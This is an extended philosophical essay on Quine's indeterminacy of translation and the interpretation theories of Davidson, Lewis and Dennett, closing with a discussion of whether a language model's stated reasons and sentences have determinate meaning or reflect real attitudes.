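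| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Ash is a rabbit | The brown rabbit is one of the two rabbits: true | The white rabbit is one of the white rabbit and the fox: true |
| Birch is a rabbit | The white rabbit is one of the two rabbits: true | The fox is one of the white rabbit and the fox: true |
| Cob is a rabbit | The fox is one of the two rabbits: false | The brown rabbit is one of the white rabbit and the fox: false |
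| Ash is white | The brown rabbit is one of the white rabbit and the fox: false | The white rabbit is one of the fox and the brown rabbit: false |
| Birch is white | The white rabbit is one of the white rabbit and the fox: true | The fox is one of the fox and the brown rabbit: true |
| Cob is white | The fox is one of the white rabbit and the fox: true | The brown rabbit is one of the fox and the brown rabbit: true |

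Every name now refers to something different, but every sentence has kept its truth value. This follows from how the references were changed. A name that referred to *x* now refers to *f*(*x*), and a predicate that was true of *x* is now true of *f*(*x*). Since no two objects share a proxy, the predicate is now true of *f*(*x*) only if it was true of *x* before. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep their truth values because their parts do. "Some rabbit is white" was true because of the white rabbit and is now true because of the fox. Sentences with "every" also keep their truth values, since *f* only reshuffles the three animals. A relation such as "chases" can change in the same way, pair by pair.

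In another example, Quine used each body's cosmic complement as its proxy. The cosmic complement is everything in the universe except that body, so "Tabitha" would name the universe minus the cat. People would still say "There's a rabbit" when a rabbit appeared, and the sentence would support the same theories as before.

Pointing at the brown rabbit and saying "Ash" would not settle the matter, because pointing can be reinterpreted too. A person who points at a name on a seating plan may be picking out a guest. Similarly, on the new interpretation, a person who points at an animal picks out its proxy.

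### Objections from predication and causation

The British philosopher Gareth Evans argued in "Identity and Predication" (1975) that the way words combine rules out translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part". Suppose the speakers have a word for white things, but won't apply it together with "gavagai" to a brown rabbit with a white tail. If "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts, they should apply both words, because the tail is a white rabbit part. Translating the colour word as "part of a white animal" would explain their refusal, but they also use the word for huts and clouds. "Part of a white thing" fails too, because the tail is itself a white thing, so its parts would be rabbit parts that are part of a white thing. To match the speakers' verdicts, the linguist has to refer to whole rabbits, and it's then simpler to say that "gavagai" applies to them.

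Quine had already considered attempts to settle what "gavagai" refers to by clever testing. He thought these tests give at most a hint about which translation manual will work most naturally. He called it a "palpably unreal" question whether such a hint shows that the choice between manuals was never open or just gives the translator a practical reason for choosing one.

Evans's argument counts against the rabbit-part manual, which needs more repairs than Quine suggested. It has less force against a proxy function, which adjusts the colour word along with everything else. In the three-animal world, "white" stops applying to the white rabbit and starts applying to the brown one, and every combination of words gets the same verdict as before. One could object that nobody could work out the new interpretation without starting from the ordinary one. That is a good reason to prefer the ordinary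 interpretation, but it counts as evidence for that interpretation's truth only if there is a fact about what words refer to.

Causal theories of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made prominent in the 1970s, supply such a fact. On these theories, roughly, a word refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to people's use of it. "Ash" names the brown rabbit because people gave that animal the name and passed it on. The white rabbit played no part in that history, so "Ash" does not refer to it, whatever the truth values of the sentences.

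Causation doesn't always single out one object, though. Quine discusses a similar problem about seeing a bowl. The light that reaches the eye comes from the bowl, but also from a patch of its surface and from its nearer half. Likewise, when a rabbit causes someone to say "Gavagai", so do its surface and its present stage. Even if causation excludes a fox or a cosmic complement, a causal theorist needs something more to exclude these closer alternatives.

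This reflects a disagreement about what reference is. George explains that Quine didn't regard it as a natural relation like fatherhood, which holds between two things whether or not anyone knows about it. For Quine, to say that a foreign word refers to rabbits is simply to choose a manual that pairs it with "rabbit". A causal theorist thinks reference is a natural relation and that a manual can get it wrong. Neither the rabbit example nor the proxy function refutes the causal view, because both rely on the assumption that an interpretation is good enough if it preserves people's verdicts on sentences.

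### From physics to whole sentences

Quine based the indeterminacy of translating whole sentences on a different argument, which he called "pressing from above". It begins with physics and has five steps.

1. Two physical theories, A and B, can contradict each other and yet agree with every possible observation, including observations that nobody makes.
2. A translator of a foreign physicist can match observation sentences directly, but her only real justification for a translation of the theoretical sentences is that it fits those matches.
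3. So one manual on which the physicist believes A and another on which she believes B may both fit the evidence, even if the translator accepts A herself.
4. More evidence wouldn't help. A and B predict the same experimental results, and if the translator asked the physicist which theory she believes, she could interpret the answer using either manual.
5. No hidden fact, such as a state of the physicist's brain, makes one manual correct.

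It follows that nothing settles whether the physicist believes A or B.

Newton's mechanics gives a rough illustration. Newton believed in absolute motion, meaning motion through space itself, but his laws imply that nobody could detect such motion if it was steady. Let A be his mechanics plus the claim that the centre of the solar system is at absolute rest. Let B be the same mechanics plus the claim that it is moving at 10 kilometres per second in a certain direction. Suppose one manual attributes A to a foreign physicist and translates one of her sentences as "The centre of the solar system is at absolute rest." Another manual attributes B to her. It adds 10 kilometres per second in that direction to every absolute velocity she mentions, so it translates the same sentence as "The centre of the solar system is moving at 10 kilometres per second." Her predictions about what anyone will see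 are the same under both manuals. But the two translations contradict each other as whole sentences, unlike "Rabbit" and "Rabbit stage", which always got the same verdict.

The first manual is simpler, and Quine allowed that simplicity could guide a translator. He also thought two manuals could need about the same amount of awkward paraphrase, in which case our choice would depend on which one we happened to find first.

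Some people will reject the first step, perhaps because they think absolute rest was never a real feature of the world, so A and B don't really disagree. Quine addressed his argument only to readers who accept that step. How much indeterminacy they must accept, he said, depends on how much of physics they think observation leaves open. Someone who thinks it leaves open only the most speculative theories has to accept indeterminate translation only for those theories. Quine himself thought observation leaves open even ordinary facts about ordinary objects, so that translation is indeterminate there too.

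### Is this only the underdetermination of science?

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had shown only that theories of meaning go beyond their evidence, as every interesting scientific theory does. Physicists can't rule out every rival to their theories of electrons, but they still take those theories to be right or wrong, and Chomsky saw no reason to treat theories of meaning differently.

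Quine replied that the indeterminacy of translation "is additional" to the openness of physics. If we adopt theory A and so answer all our questions about physics, we can still translate the foreigner as believing A or as believing B.

This reply works only if settling every question about physics also settles every question about the physicist, including her brain. Quine thought it did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that he was a physicalist, who held that nothing in the world changes without some change in its smallest physical parts. On this view, if both manuals fit all the physical facts, no further fact could make one right and the other wrong.

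But Quine argued only that both manuals can fit everything a person is disposed to say. He didn't show that both fit the complete physical facts, which are a much larger set. He observed only that we shouldn't expect the brain to have a separate mechanism for every distinction we can draw in talk about minds. That is a reason to doubt that some mechanism must separate believing A from believing B, but it doesn't show that none does.

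To close the gap, Quine relied on behaviourism about language. Yoes raises the usual objection that this seems inconsistent with Quine's own philosophy of science. Quine accepted theoretical terms in physics that go beyond any particular observation, so he could have treated "meaning" as a theoretical term too. Quine replied in *Pursuit of Truth* that linguists, unlike psychologists, have no choice but to be behaviourists. Because we all learn our language by watching what other people do and being corrected by them, he concluded that meaning includes nothing beyond what behaviour in observable circumstances can reveal.

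This seems too quick. What people learn when they learn a language may go beyond the evidence they had, just as someone who has only seen the outsides of rabbits can correctly believe that they have insides. Quine has a better argument, which compares speakers to bushes trimmed to the same outline but with very different twigs inside. Two English speakers may be wired quite differently and understand each other perfectly, so the wiring can't be what they share when they share a language. The wiring could still help to settle what one of them believes.

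Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, makes a related criticism. Quine's linguist prefers translations that make the speakers' beliefs psychologically plausible and their grammar simple enough to learn. Quine never specified exactly which evidence counts, and Bostrom argues that this makes the thesis just as vague. If any psychological evidence is admissible, it's hard to know in advance that two manuals would fit all of it equally well. Bostrom concludes that nobody had given a good argument for or against the thesis.

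### Which thesis is better supported

The case for the inscrutability of reference is stronger. Quine thought there was little room to debate it, and anyone can check the three-animal example line by line. The remaining dispute is over the assumption that only people's verdicts on sentences could fix reference, which causal theorists deny.

Quine admitted that he couldn't illustrate the indeterminacy of whole sentences from real languages, because radical translation is rare and nobody is going to do it successfully twice for the same language. He found an artificial example by Levy, based on measurement in unusual geometries, plausible. He was less impressed by Massey's example, which swaps affirmation with negation, "and" with "or", and "all" with "some", so that it conflicts with the ordinary translation of every sentence. It works only if the translator takes people to be denying the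 sentences they volunteer, and Quine called this reversal gratuitous. Without a convincing example, the thesis rests on the argument from physics, which depends on the claim that no hidden fact could decide between the manuals. That claim is the least secure of the five steps. It also matters more for interpreting stated reasons than indeterminacy of reference does, because people who disagree over whether a sentence is a report or a justification usually agree about what its words refer to.

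### The translator's own language

Quine applied both theses to one's own language. With two rival manuals for translating between English and the gavagai speakers' language, a person could translate an English sentence into that language using one manual and back using the other, and get an English sentence that isn't equivalent to the original. Proxy functions also work within English, so a linguist could take her neighbour's word "rabbit" to refer to the cosmic complements of rabbits.

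This looks like a paradox, because the neighbour could do the same to her, and she has no private evidence about what her words refer to. Yet Quine insisted that his own word "rabbit" referred to rabbits. George explains that for Quine the two claims are answers to different questions. Asking what someone else's word refers to is asking how to translate it into one's own language, and several translations may be equally good. In their own language, people take words at face value, so "'rabbit' refers to rabbits" is trivially true. They can later treat those words as a foreign language, but they need to take some language at face value to do so. For example, a speaker who decides that her old word "rabbit" could refer to cabbages is using "cabbages" to refer to cabbages.

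## Interpreting a speaker: Davidson, Lewis and Dennett

Quine's linguist wanted to know what people's sentences mean. Someone interpreting a person's stated reason for acting also needs to know what that person believes and wants. The interpreter can't observe meanings, beliefs or desires directly.

Suppose a diner turns down the lobster and says, "It's too rich for me." He may mean that it is fatty, believe that it comes in cream, and want a light meal. Or he may mean that it is expensive, believe that it costs $60, and want to save money. Either account explains what he said and did, but a mixture of the two doesn't. A man who only wants to save money has no reason to refuse lobster because it comes in cream. His listener therefore has to work out meaning, belief and desire together. If he then orders a plain grilled fish for $70, she can tell that he isn't trying to save money. The harder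 question is what to say when two accounts fit everything she could ever learn about him.

### Davidson's radical interpretation

Davidson took up this problem in "Radical Interpretation" (1973) and "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974). His interpreter, like Quine's linguist, begins with no knowledge of the speaker's language or beliefs. Her evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances. She can often tell that someone holds a sentence true without knowing what it means, as a tourist can tell that a stallholder is insisting on something. Gross (2012) explains in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics* that Davidson also let her use which sentences the speaker prefers to be true, which brings in the speaker's desires.

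The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes how an interpreter would proceed with a German speaker. She notices that he holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, when it is raining near him. After many similar observations, she concludes that German speakers hold "Es regnet" true when, and only when, it is raining near them. She takes this to support a claim about the sentence itself: "Es regnet", spoken at a certain time, is true if and only if it is raining near the speaker at that time. Philosophers call this claim a T-sentence, an idea from the logician Alfred Tarski. Davidson thought that people understand a sentence when they know under what condition it would be true.

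A language has an unlimited number of sentences, so the interpreter needs a theory that produces a T-sentence for each from a limited number of rules. One rule might be that "der Schnee" refers to snow, and another that "ist weiss" is true of white things. Together they imply that "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

A T-sentence can be true and still get the meaning wrong. "'Der Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is true, because snow is white and grass is green. Davidson answered that the interpreter has to test the whole theory. If her rules link "Schnee" to grass, they will fail as soon as a speaker points at snow and says "Das ist Schnee." Her T-sentences also have to be laws that hold even in situations that never arise. If snow were grey and grass were still green, "Der Schnee ist weiss" would be false, but the T-sentence about grass would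 imply that it was true.

So far the interpreter has assumed that the speaker believes it is raining when it is. She needs some assumption of this kind, because whether he holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what he believes. She could work out either from the other, but she starts with neither. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, quote Davidson's solution, "a method for holding one factor steady while the other is studied".

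That method is the principle of charity, which for Davidson has two parts. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are largely consistent and that he reasons logically. She also assumes that he believes what she would believe in his position, especially about what is in front of them both. Davidson considered charity necessary rather than generous, because someone whose behaviour showed too little consistency would have no beliefs or meanings to find.

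A charitable interpreter can still attribute false beliefs to a speaker. Suppose he is indoors with the blinds down while someone sprays the window with a hose, and he says "Es regnet." She would believe it was raining if she were in his place, so she should attribute that false belief to him. The aim is to make him intelligible, and a reasonable mistake is more intelligible than a true belief he had no reason to hold.

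### One utterance, two accounts

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of Davidson's in which charity may not give a single answer. A woman looks at an emerald and says, "That emerald is blue." Two combinations of belief and meaning fit her remark.

| | What she means by "blue" | What she believes | Her remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| First account | Green | The emerald is green | True |
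| Second account | Blue | The emerald is blue | False |

Her other statements will often favour one account. If she also calls grass and limes blue, the first is much better, because the second would make her wrong about the colour of most plants. Listeners often make this kind of adjustment. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, a speaker says "connive" when he means "conspire", and the hearer understands him but thinks he is mistaken about the word. If the woman calls grass green and the sky blue, and has only read about emeralds in a badly printed book, the better account is the second, that she uses "blue" as we do and has picked up a false belief.

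Now suppose she calls grass green and the sky blue, but also calls emeralds and a few other things of the same bluish green blue, even though she has handled plenty of emeralds. Perhaps her word "blue" covers a slightly wider range of shades than ours, or perhaps she uses the word as we do but misjudges those shades. Showing her a bluish-green paint sample won't settle which, because either way she'll say that it matches the emerald and is blue.

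We could tell her that other people call the emerald green. She might reply, "Oh, I use the word differently," or "Then I was wrong about its colour." Most people would accept her answer. But a determined interpreter could reinterpret her other words to fit either reply, and Davidson thought that in some cases no fact would make one interpretation correct. The interpreter can use either, as long as he does so consistently.

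### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Davidson thought this indeterminacy was harmless, and he compared it to measuring temperature on different scales. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also at 0 degrees Celsius, and the two figures don't conflict or give us reason to doubt that temperature is real. Similarly, he argued, two interpretations can describe the same thoughts differently without giving us reason to doubt that the thoughts are real.

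According to Gross, Davidson thought that there are no facts about meaning beyond the evidence available to an interpreter, so two theories that fit all the evidence equally well also capture all the facts equally well. Davidson would say that both are correct, whereas Quine said that neither of two such translations is the correct one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is less clear, because it describes Davidson's indeterminacy as a problem only about knowledge, which could suggest that one interpretation is right but we can't tell which.

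The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is harmless because the rule F = 1.8C + 32 converts every statement on one scale into a statement on the other, and switching scales doesn't change any weather forecast. By that standard, two interpretations of a person differ only in notation if a rule converts every claim in one into a claim in the other, and both give the same predictions about what the person would say or do in any situation.

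One of Davidson's examples passes this test. An interpreter could take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. The two changes cancel out, as with Quine's proxy functions, so "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true and the speaker will still get on the right train.

The emerald is less straightforward. Suppose the woman wants a stone to match a bright blue dress. We might expect her to buy the emerald if she believes it is blue, but not if she believes it is green. If she leaves it in the shop, an interpreter who says she believes it is blue has to change something else, such as what colour he thinks she wants. He may eventually match every prediction of an interpreter who says she believes it is green, but he can't do so by changing only that one belief.

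The diner's two motives fail the test because no rule converts one desire into the other. A man who wants to save money and a man who wants a light meal would choose differently if offered a cheap cream soup. Davidson also held, in his 1963 paper, that when a person acts for a reason, the reason causes the action. So if the diner refused the lobster because of its price, an interpreter who says he refused it because of the cream is wrong about what happened.

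Davidson could reply that two interpreters may be describing the same cause in different words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he treated a reason and an action as events that can be described in various ways. But this reply helps only where each description can be converted into the other. The temperature comparison fits "Rome" and possibly the emerald, but it doesn't show that most disputes about motive are harmless.

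### Lewis and the physical facts

The philosopher David Lewis asked a slightly different question in a 1974 paper, also called "Radical Interpretation". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves and how the world affects him. Lewis asked what those facts determine about Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences, not how anyone could collect the evidence. He proposed six principles that link the physical facts to those beliefs, desires and meanings.

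| Principle | What an interpretation of Karl should do |
|---|---|
| Charity | Give him the beliefs and desires he ought to have, which are mostly like ours, while allowing for mistakes that his circumstances explain |
| Rationalization | Give him beliefs and desires that provide good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | Treat him as willing to assert only what he thinks is very probably true |
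| Generativity | Derive the meanings of his sentences from a finite set of rules, as simply and uniformly as possible |
| Manifestation | Give him beliefs and desires that can show in his behaviour, especially in what he says, unless he is deceiving himself |
| Triangle | Keep his beliefs, desires and meanings the same whatever language the interpreter uses to state them |

Lewis thought that Davidson had relied on only three of these, charity, generativity and the triangle principle, and had paid too much attention to language. Lewis began with beliefs and desires. For example, an interpreter of the diner would first look at everything he does. If he drives an old car and washes plastic bags to reuse them, he probably wants to save money. She would then apply the principle of truthfulness and conclude that by "rich" he means "expensive".

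This order makes a person's stated reason one more piece of behaviour for the interpreter to explain. If she assumes he is truthful, she can treat it as what he believes about his motive, but that belief could be false. The exception for self-deception also matters because it covers the cases in which people most often disagree about someone's real reason.

Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy would remain. He thought a good grammar could take "gavagai" to apply either to rabbits or to brief stages of them, "and that's that". But he doubted that two interpretations could meet all six principles perfectly and still give Karl radically different beliefs and desires. He said nobody had produced a convincing example, and if someone did, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the principles.

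That last move makes his position very hard to refute, because every apparent counterexample becomes a reason to look for a seventh principle. The move is reasonable only if we're already confident that there is a fact about what Karl wants. Most people are confident that there is a fact about what they themselves want, but Quine would have said they need to defend that confidence.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1977 that even a perfect theory of the world would leave open what its words refer to. Adding a sentence to the theory to say how words refer would not help, because the words of that sentence could be reinterpreted too. Lewis later responded by adding something like a further constraint. He held that some properties are more natural than others, and that a word refers to the most natural property that fits its use.

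An example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman helps explain Lewis's reply. Suppose "grue" applies to green things until a certain date and to blue things after it. Before that date, everything people have said about green things fits the hypothesis that by "green" they mean grue. Lewis thought they still mean green, because green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't. He took this to be a basic fact about the world, so it can restrict what our words refer to without our having to state it in words that Putnam could reinterpret.

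Some philosophers doubt that properties have this objective ranking. Even if they do, the ranking won't settle many disputes about motives. It rules out the suggestion that the diner wants to save money until next Tuesday and waste it afterwards. But it doesn't help us choose between wanting to save money and wanting a light meal, because both are ordinary desires.

### Dennett's real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) starts from how we predict behaviour. If someone throws a brick at a man's head, we can predict that he'll duck, because we assume that he sees it and doesn't want it to hit him. Nobody could make that prediction by tracing light into his eyes and signals along his nerves. When we treat something as a rational agent and predict what it will do from its beliefs and desires, we take what Dennett calls the intentional stance. The alternatives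 are the design stance, which relies on how a thing is supposed to work, and the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics.

The intentional stance can be useful even when we know all the physics. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, a huge arrangement of cells could run a program that plays chess. Applying the rule would predict every cell perfectly but take an enormous amount of work. Someone who realized that the cells were playing chess could usually predict the next move in her head.

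Dennett thinks that beliefs are real because they belong to patterns in behaviour that make such predictions possible. He uses a picture to explain what makes a pattern real. It consists of 900 black and white dots, printed in ten rows so that they form five black bars. We could send someone the picture by listing every dot as black or white, which takes 900 bits. If the printer got only nine dots wrong, we could instead send a short description of the bars and the positions of the nine mistakes. Each position takes at most 10 bits, so the list of mistakes adds about 90. The bars are a real pattern because describing them lets us send the picture in fewer bits. If the printer had got half the dots wrong at random, describing the bars would not save any bits.

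People can predict the same series successfully using different patterns. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, which he calls noise. Brown uses a complicated pattern that also predicts some of that noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to work harder. Both get rich, so if Brown says that his pattern is the real one, Jones can reply that his own also wins money.

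Dennett then has Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires agree in outline but not in every detail, so the two men sometimes make different predictions. In Dennett's most dramatic case, Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Brown was right that time, but Jones may have been right in just as many of their other disagreements. Each treats his own failures as noise. Dennett thinks that if their successes show no pattern that would let either improve his account, no deeper fact makes one account the true one.

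This is why Dennett calls Davidson's comparison with temperature scales "a flawed analogy". People never make different bets just because their thermometers use different scales. The test of notation has a further problem, because people can agree on every prediction and still disagree about what something is doing. In an example from Dennett's earlier work, two people agree on everything a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and so about which of its outputs are errors.

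Dennett thinks an interpretation is wrong if it needs too many excuses. An example would be someone who insists that Ella didn't mean to shoot herself, since she thought the bullets were chocolates in foil, and who then has to invent another fantasy to explain why she thought so.

A natural objection is that Ella's brain could show who was right. Dennett admits that details of what is happening in her just before she acts would favour Brown. But he says that anyone who uses such details has given up the intentional stance for one of the others. This answer isn't fully convincing, because if the details showed which consideration was leading to her decision, they would be evidence about her reasons, whatever stance we were taking when we found them.

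Dennett's better answer is that the brain may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to either account. He produced similar pictures of bars in two ways. One program printed exact bars and then added noise. The other never started with exact bars. It scattered dots more thickly around five centres, then repeatedly picked small groups of dots and made each group match its majority, which gradually sharpened the edges. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs resemble the first process, with exact formulas in the brain and errors added later. Dennett suspected that they resemble the second, and that words make our thoughts look more definite than they are.

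Dennett argued only that, if Fodor is wrong, two interpretations could remain permanently tied. He didn't claim to have proved Fodor wrong, so his argument doesn't establish that anyone's motives are indeterminate. Whether they are depends partly on how brains work, which we could investigate.

### A gift with two motives

The three views imply different conclusions about an ordinary dispute over motive. Suppose Helen gives money to a hospital and says, "I wanted to help the patients." Ann believes her. Ben thinks she wanted people to admire her. Over ten years Helen receives 100 appeals for money, and Ann and Ben each predict whether she will give. They are both right about 70 and both wrong about 10. They disagree about the other 20, and each is right about half of those, so each gets 80 out of 100.

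Davidson could not easily treat this as a difference in notation, because Ann and Ben made different predictions 20 times. He would tell them to look again for the account that makes the most sense of everything Helen says and does. If two accounts still fitted all the possible evidence equally well, he would say both captured the facts. But he would have to explain how Helen's wish to help and her wish for admiration could be the same cause under two descriptions.

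Lewis would say that Ann and Ben have looked at too little evidence. All the physical facts about Helen, including what goes on in her brain, might favour one of their interpretations. If those facts and his six principles still left both interpretations open, he would suspect that a principle was missing.

Dennett would say that Ann and Ben may both have found real patterns, and that there may be no further fact about what Helen really wanted. But this holds only if the cases each of them gets right are scattered at random. If Ben tends to be right when the hospital publishes donors' names and Ann when it doesn't, then someone who says that Helen has both motives could be right more often than either of them. Ann and Ben would then each have described part of the truth, as probably happens in many disputes about motive.

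Ann and Ben can't settle their disagreement by appealing to Helen's own explanation. Ann takes it as a true report, while Ben takes it as self-deception or as the polite thing to say. How each of them reads it depends on the rest of their interpretation of Helen.

### Whether beliefs depend on interpreters

All three philosophers defend some form of interpretationism, the view that a person has a belief or desire if the best interpretation of her includes it. The main objection is that this makes people's minds depend on other people. A hermit whom nobody meets still has desires, and Helen's motive doesn't change when Ben leaves the room and Ann comes in.

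Interpretationists can reply that their view concerns what the best interpretation would be, whether or not anyone produces it. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Dennett writes that a pattern exists if there is an efficient enough description of the data, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He adds that creatures with different senses or interests might notice existing patterns that we miss.

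This answers the worry about the hermit, but some dependence on observers remains, because Dennett says that when two interpretations tie, the choice between them would be up to the observer. Ann and Ben can choose only among patterns that exist, and neither of them could predict Helen's gifts by supposing that she wanted to harm the patients. Still, the question of what she really wanted would have no answer, and many people will find that hard to accept about a motive of their own.

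*Really Real Patterns* (2022) objects that it is unclear how real Dennett thinks beliefs are, and proposes a stricter standard based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short computer program should be able to work out the interpretation. This would exclude accounts that need a long list of special cases, but two equally short programs could still produce different accounts of the same person.

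Gross discusses another difficulty, raised by Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, who point out that we usually know what we want without observing our own behaviour. They argue that an interpreter who finds two accounts that fit Helen's behaviour should allow that one is right and the other wrong, because Helen may know which. Gross replies that they have confused how someone knows a fact with what the fact consists in. Helen may know her motive without evidence, even though there is nothing more to it than an ideal interpreter could learn by watching her. To refute Davidson, Lepore and Ludwig would need to show that what she knows about herself could conflict with that interpreter's conclusions.

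Gross thinks a more serious challenge to Davidson comes from psychology and neuroscience. Experiments on how people process language can produce evidence that neither the speaker nor someone watching her could readily observe. If such evidence favoured one of two interpretations that both fitted all her behaviour, her behaviour alone would not determine what she meant. This would count against Davidson much more than against Lewis, because the physical facts Lewis uses to interpret Karl already include what happens inside him.

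## Whether the indeterminacy arguments apply to language models

Quine and Davidson wrote about interpreting people. Their arguments might apply more strongly to a language model, because people disagree about whether a model has any beliefs or desires. But the arguments might instead apply less strongly, because researchers can record everything a network computes, which nobody can do with a brain.

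Philosophers call beliefs, desires and similar states propositional attitudes, or just attitudes. The argument that a model's stated reasons are indeterminate has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A stated reason is a report only if the model has a determinate attitude that the text expresses.
2. A system has whatever attitudes the best interpretation of its behaviour and internal organisation gives it.
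3. Several incompatible interpretations can be equally good.
4. So there may be no fact about which reason was operative, and then nothing makes the stated reason a report.

An abstract for a conference talk, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), argues that anyone who accepts premise 2 must face the problem in premise 3, but leaves open whether to accept premise 2. In the earlier example, the lender's model refused a woman a loan and wrote that her debt payments were too high. One interpreter thinks the model believes she can't afford the loan and wants to avoid bad loans. Another thinks it believes a loan officer would refuse her and wants to write what a loan officer would write. If both accounts fit everything about the model equally well, the argument implies that nothing makes either the real reason for the refusal.

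Premise 1 is true of people, since someone who sincerely reports her reason expresses a belief about it. But it is too strong for a language model. The model's text could meet the truth and dependence conditions without expressing an attitude, as a fuel gauge's reading can.

The premises are also only about attitudes, so the conclusion about operative reasons follows only if an operative reason is an attitude, as it is on Davidson's account of human action. But her debts could be the operative reason simply because the network computed how heavy they were and the result led to "Rejected". In that case the model's operative reason could be determinate even if its attitudes were indeterminate.

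Someone who accepts the argument could reply that this description is already an interpretation. The network contains only numbers, and somebody has to decide that certain numbers represent the weight of her debts. This reply is better than the original argument because it doesn't depend on whether models have minds.

### Whether English text needs translating

Quine's linguist had no dictionary, whereas a language model and its readers both use English. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) warns against assuming that this shared language makes translation unnecessary. It applies Quine's "gavagai" example to ChatGPT and argues that using our words doesn't show that ChatGPT has our concepts. One of its examples is an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. A picture of a wolf on grass would expose that mistake, so the example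 shows that a familiar word can mislead us, but not that there is no fact about what the classifier responds to.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model's sentences mean anything. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain how the sentences could have meaning even if models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the original does, even if the page blew into the machine by accident. Similarly, a model's words can inherit their meaning from the human text in its training data.

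Copying words isn't enough to give a new sentence meaning. A program that picks words at random might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", and Lederman and Mahowald compare the result to sand blown by the wind into the shape of a sentence. They think a language model's sentences are different because the model is sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible, meaning that someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. A model trained on intelligible text mostly produces intelligible text, but it would have produced gibberish if it had been trained on gibberish. They argue that because of this sensitivity, the words the model puts together can form a meaningful new sentence, even if the sentence is false.

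Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject this. They argue that words need a speaker's intentions to have any meaning, and that models have no intentions of the right kind. In their example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window and thinks it's the animal, though everyone else can see what it is. She says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention must help to determine what "bat" meant. On their view, readers give a model's output "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, as we would if an ant happened to leave a trail in the shape of an English sentence.

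Part of their case against models is weak. They claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket. That is true of the vector the network starts with, but attention layers then add information from earlier words, so the activation at "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. The network can therefore distinguish the two uses, although this doesn't show that the model intends to refer to an animal.

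They also object to the photocopier comparison. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model that learned from its writing would end up with the same weights and outputs as ours, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility. This doesn't seem to follow, because the example changes only what the sentences mean, and people who speak English\* can still understand them. A photocopier in that community would also produce the same marks as ours, and its copies would mean what the English\* originals meant.

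Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about ambiguity is more relevant to stated reasons. The lender's model wrote, "Her debt payments are too high for her income, so I am rejecting this application." The word "so" can mean that the debts caused the decision or that they justify it. The rest of a conversation usually shows which meaning of "bat" makes sense, but both meanings of "so" make sense here, and we would normally ask what the writer intended. If the model had no intention, there may be no fact about whether its sentence meant that the debts caused the decision or only that they justified it.

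Even if we settle what the sentence means, we still don't know how it relates to the refusal. A clerk might stamp every refusal "Refused because debts are too high". Everyone would understand the stamp, but the stated reason would often be wrong. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, the model's sentence gets its meaning from what people wrote about other decisions, so we can't learn from that meaning what happened inside this network.

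Conversely, a meaningless text could still be good evidence of the operative reason. Lederman and Mahowald mention Paul Grice's idea of natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire, and ask what the "fire" would be for a model's text. When the text states a reason, an obvious candidate is the operative reason. If the model wrote about debts only when debts had led to the refusal, an applicant could rely on its explanation even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye were right that the explanation had no meaning of its own. They accept that people can learn things from a model's outputs.

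### Whether a model has attitudes to interpret

Lederman and Mahowald then argue that models do have attitudes. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe him or her. It described "Marion Starlight", who helped to lead the French Revolution, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. It can't have inherited that reference from human writing, because the task required a name nobody had used for him before. On the standard theory, introducing a new name requires an intention to refer to someone. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the intentions of the model's trainers, its creators, the person who wrote the prompt or the reader could fix the name's reference instead, and find problems with each. They conclude that the example is some evidence that models have intentions of their own.

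Interpretationism would explain how a model could have beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald say that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is good if it makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of situations and is easy to use. Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and it then writes that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We can predict this easily if we suppose that the model believes what it was told. We could also predict it from the model's weights, but only with an enormous amount of work. The early chatbot ELIZA doesn't qualify as having beliefs and desires, because treating it as a lookup table predicts its mistakes better.

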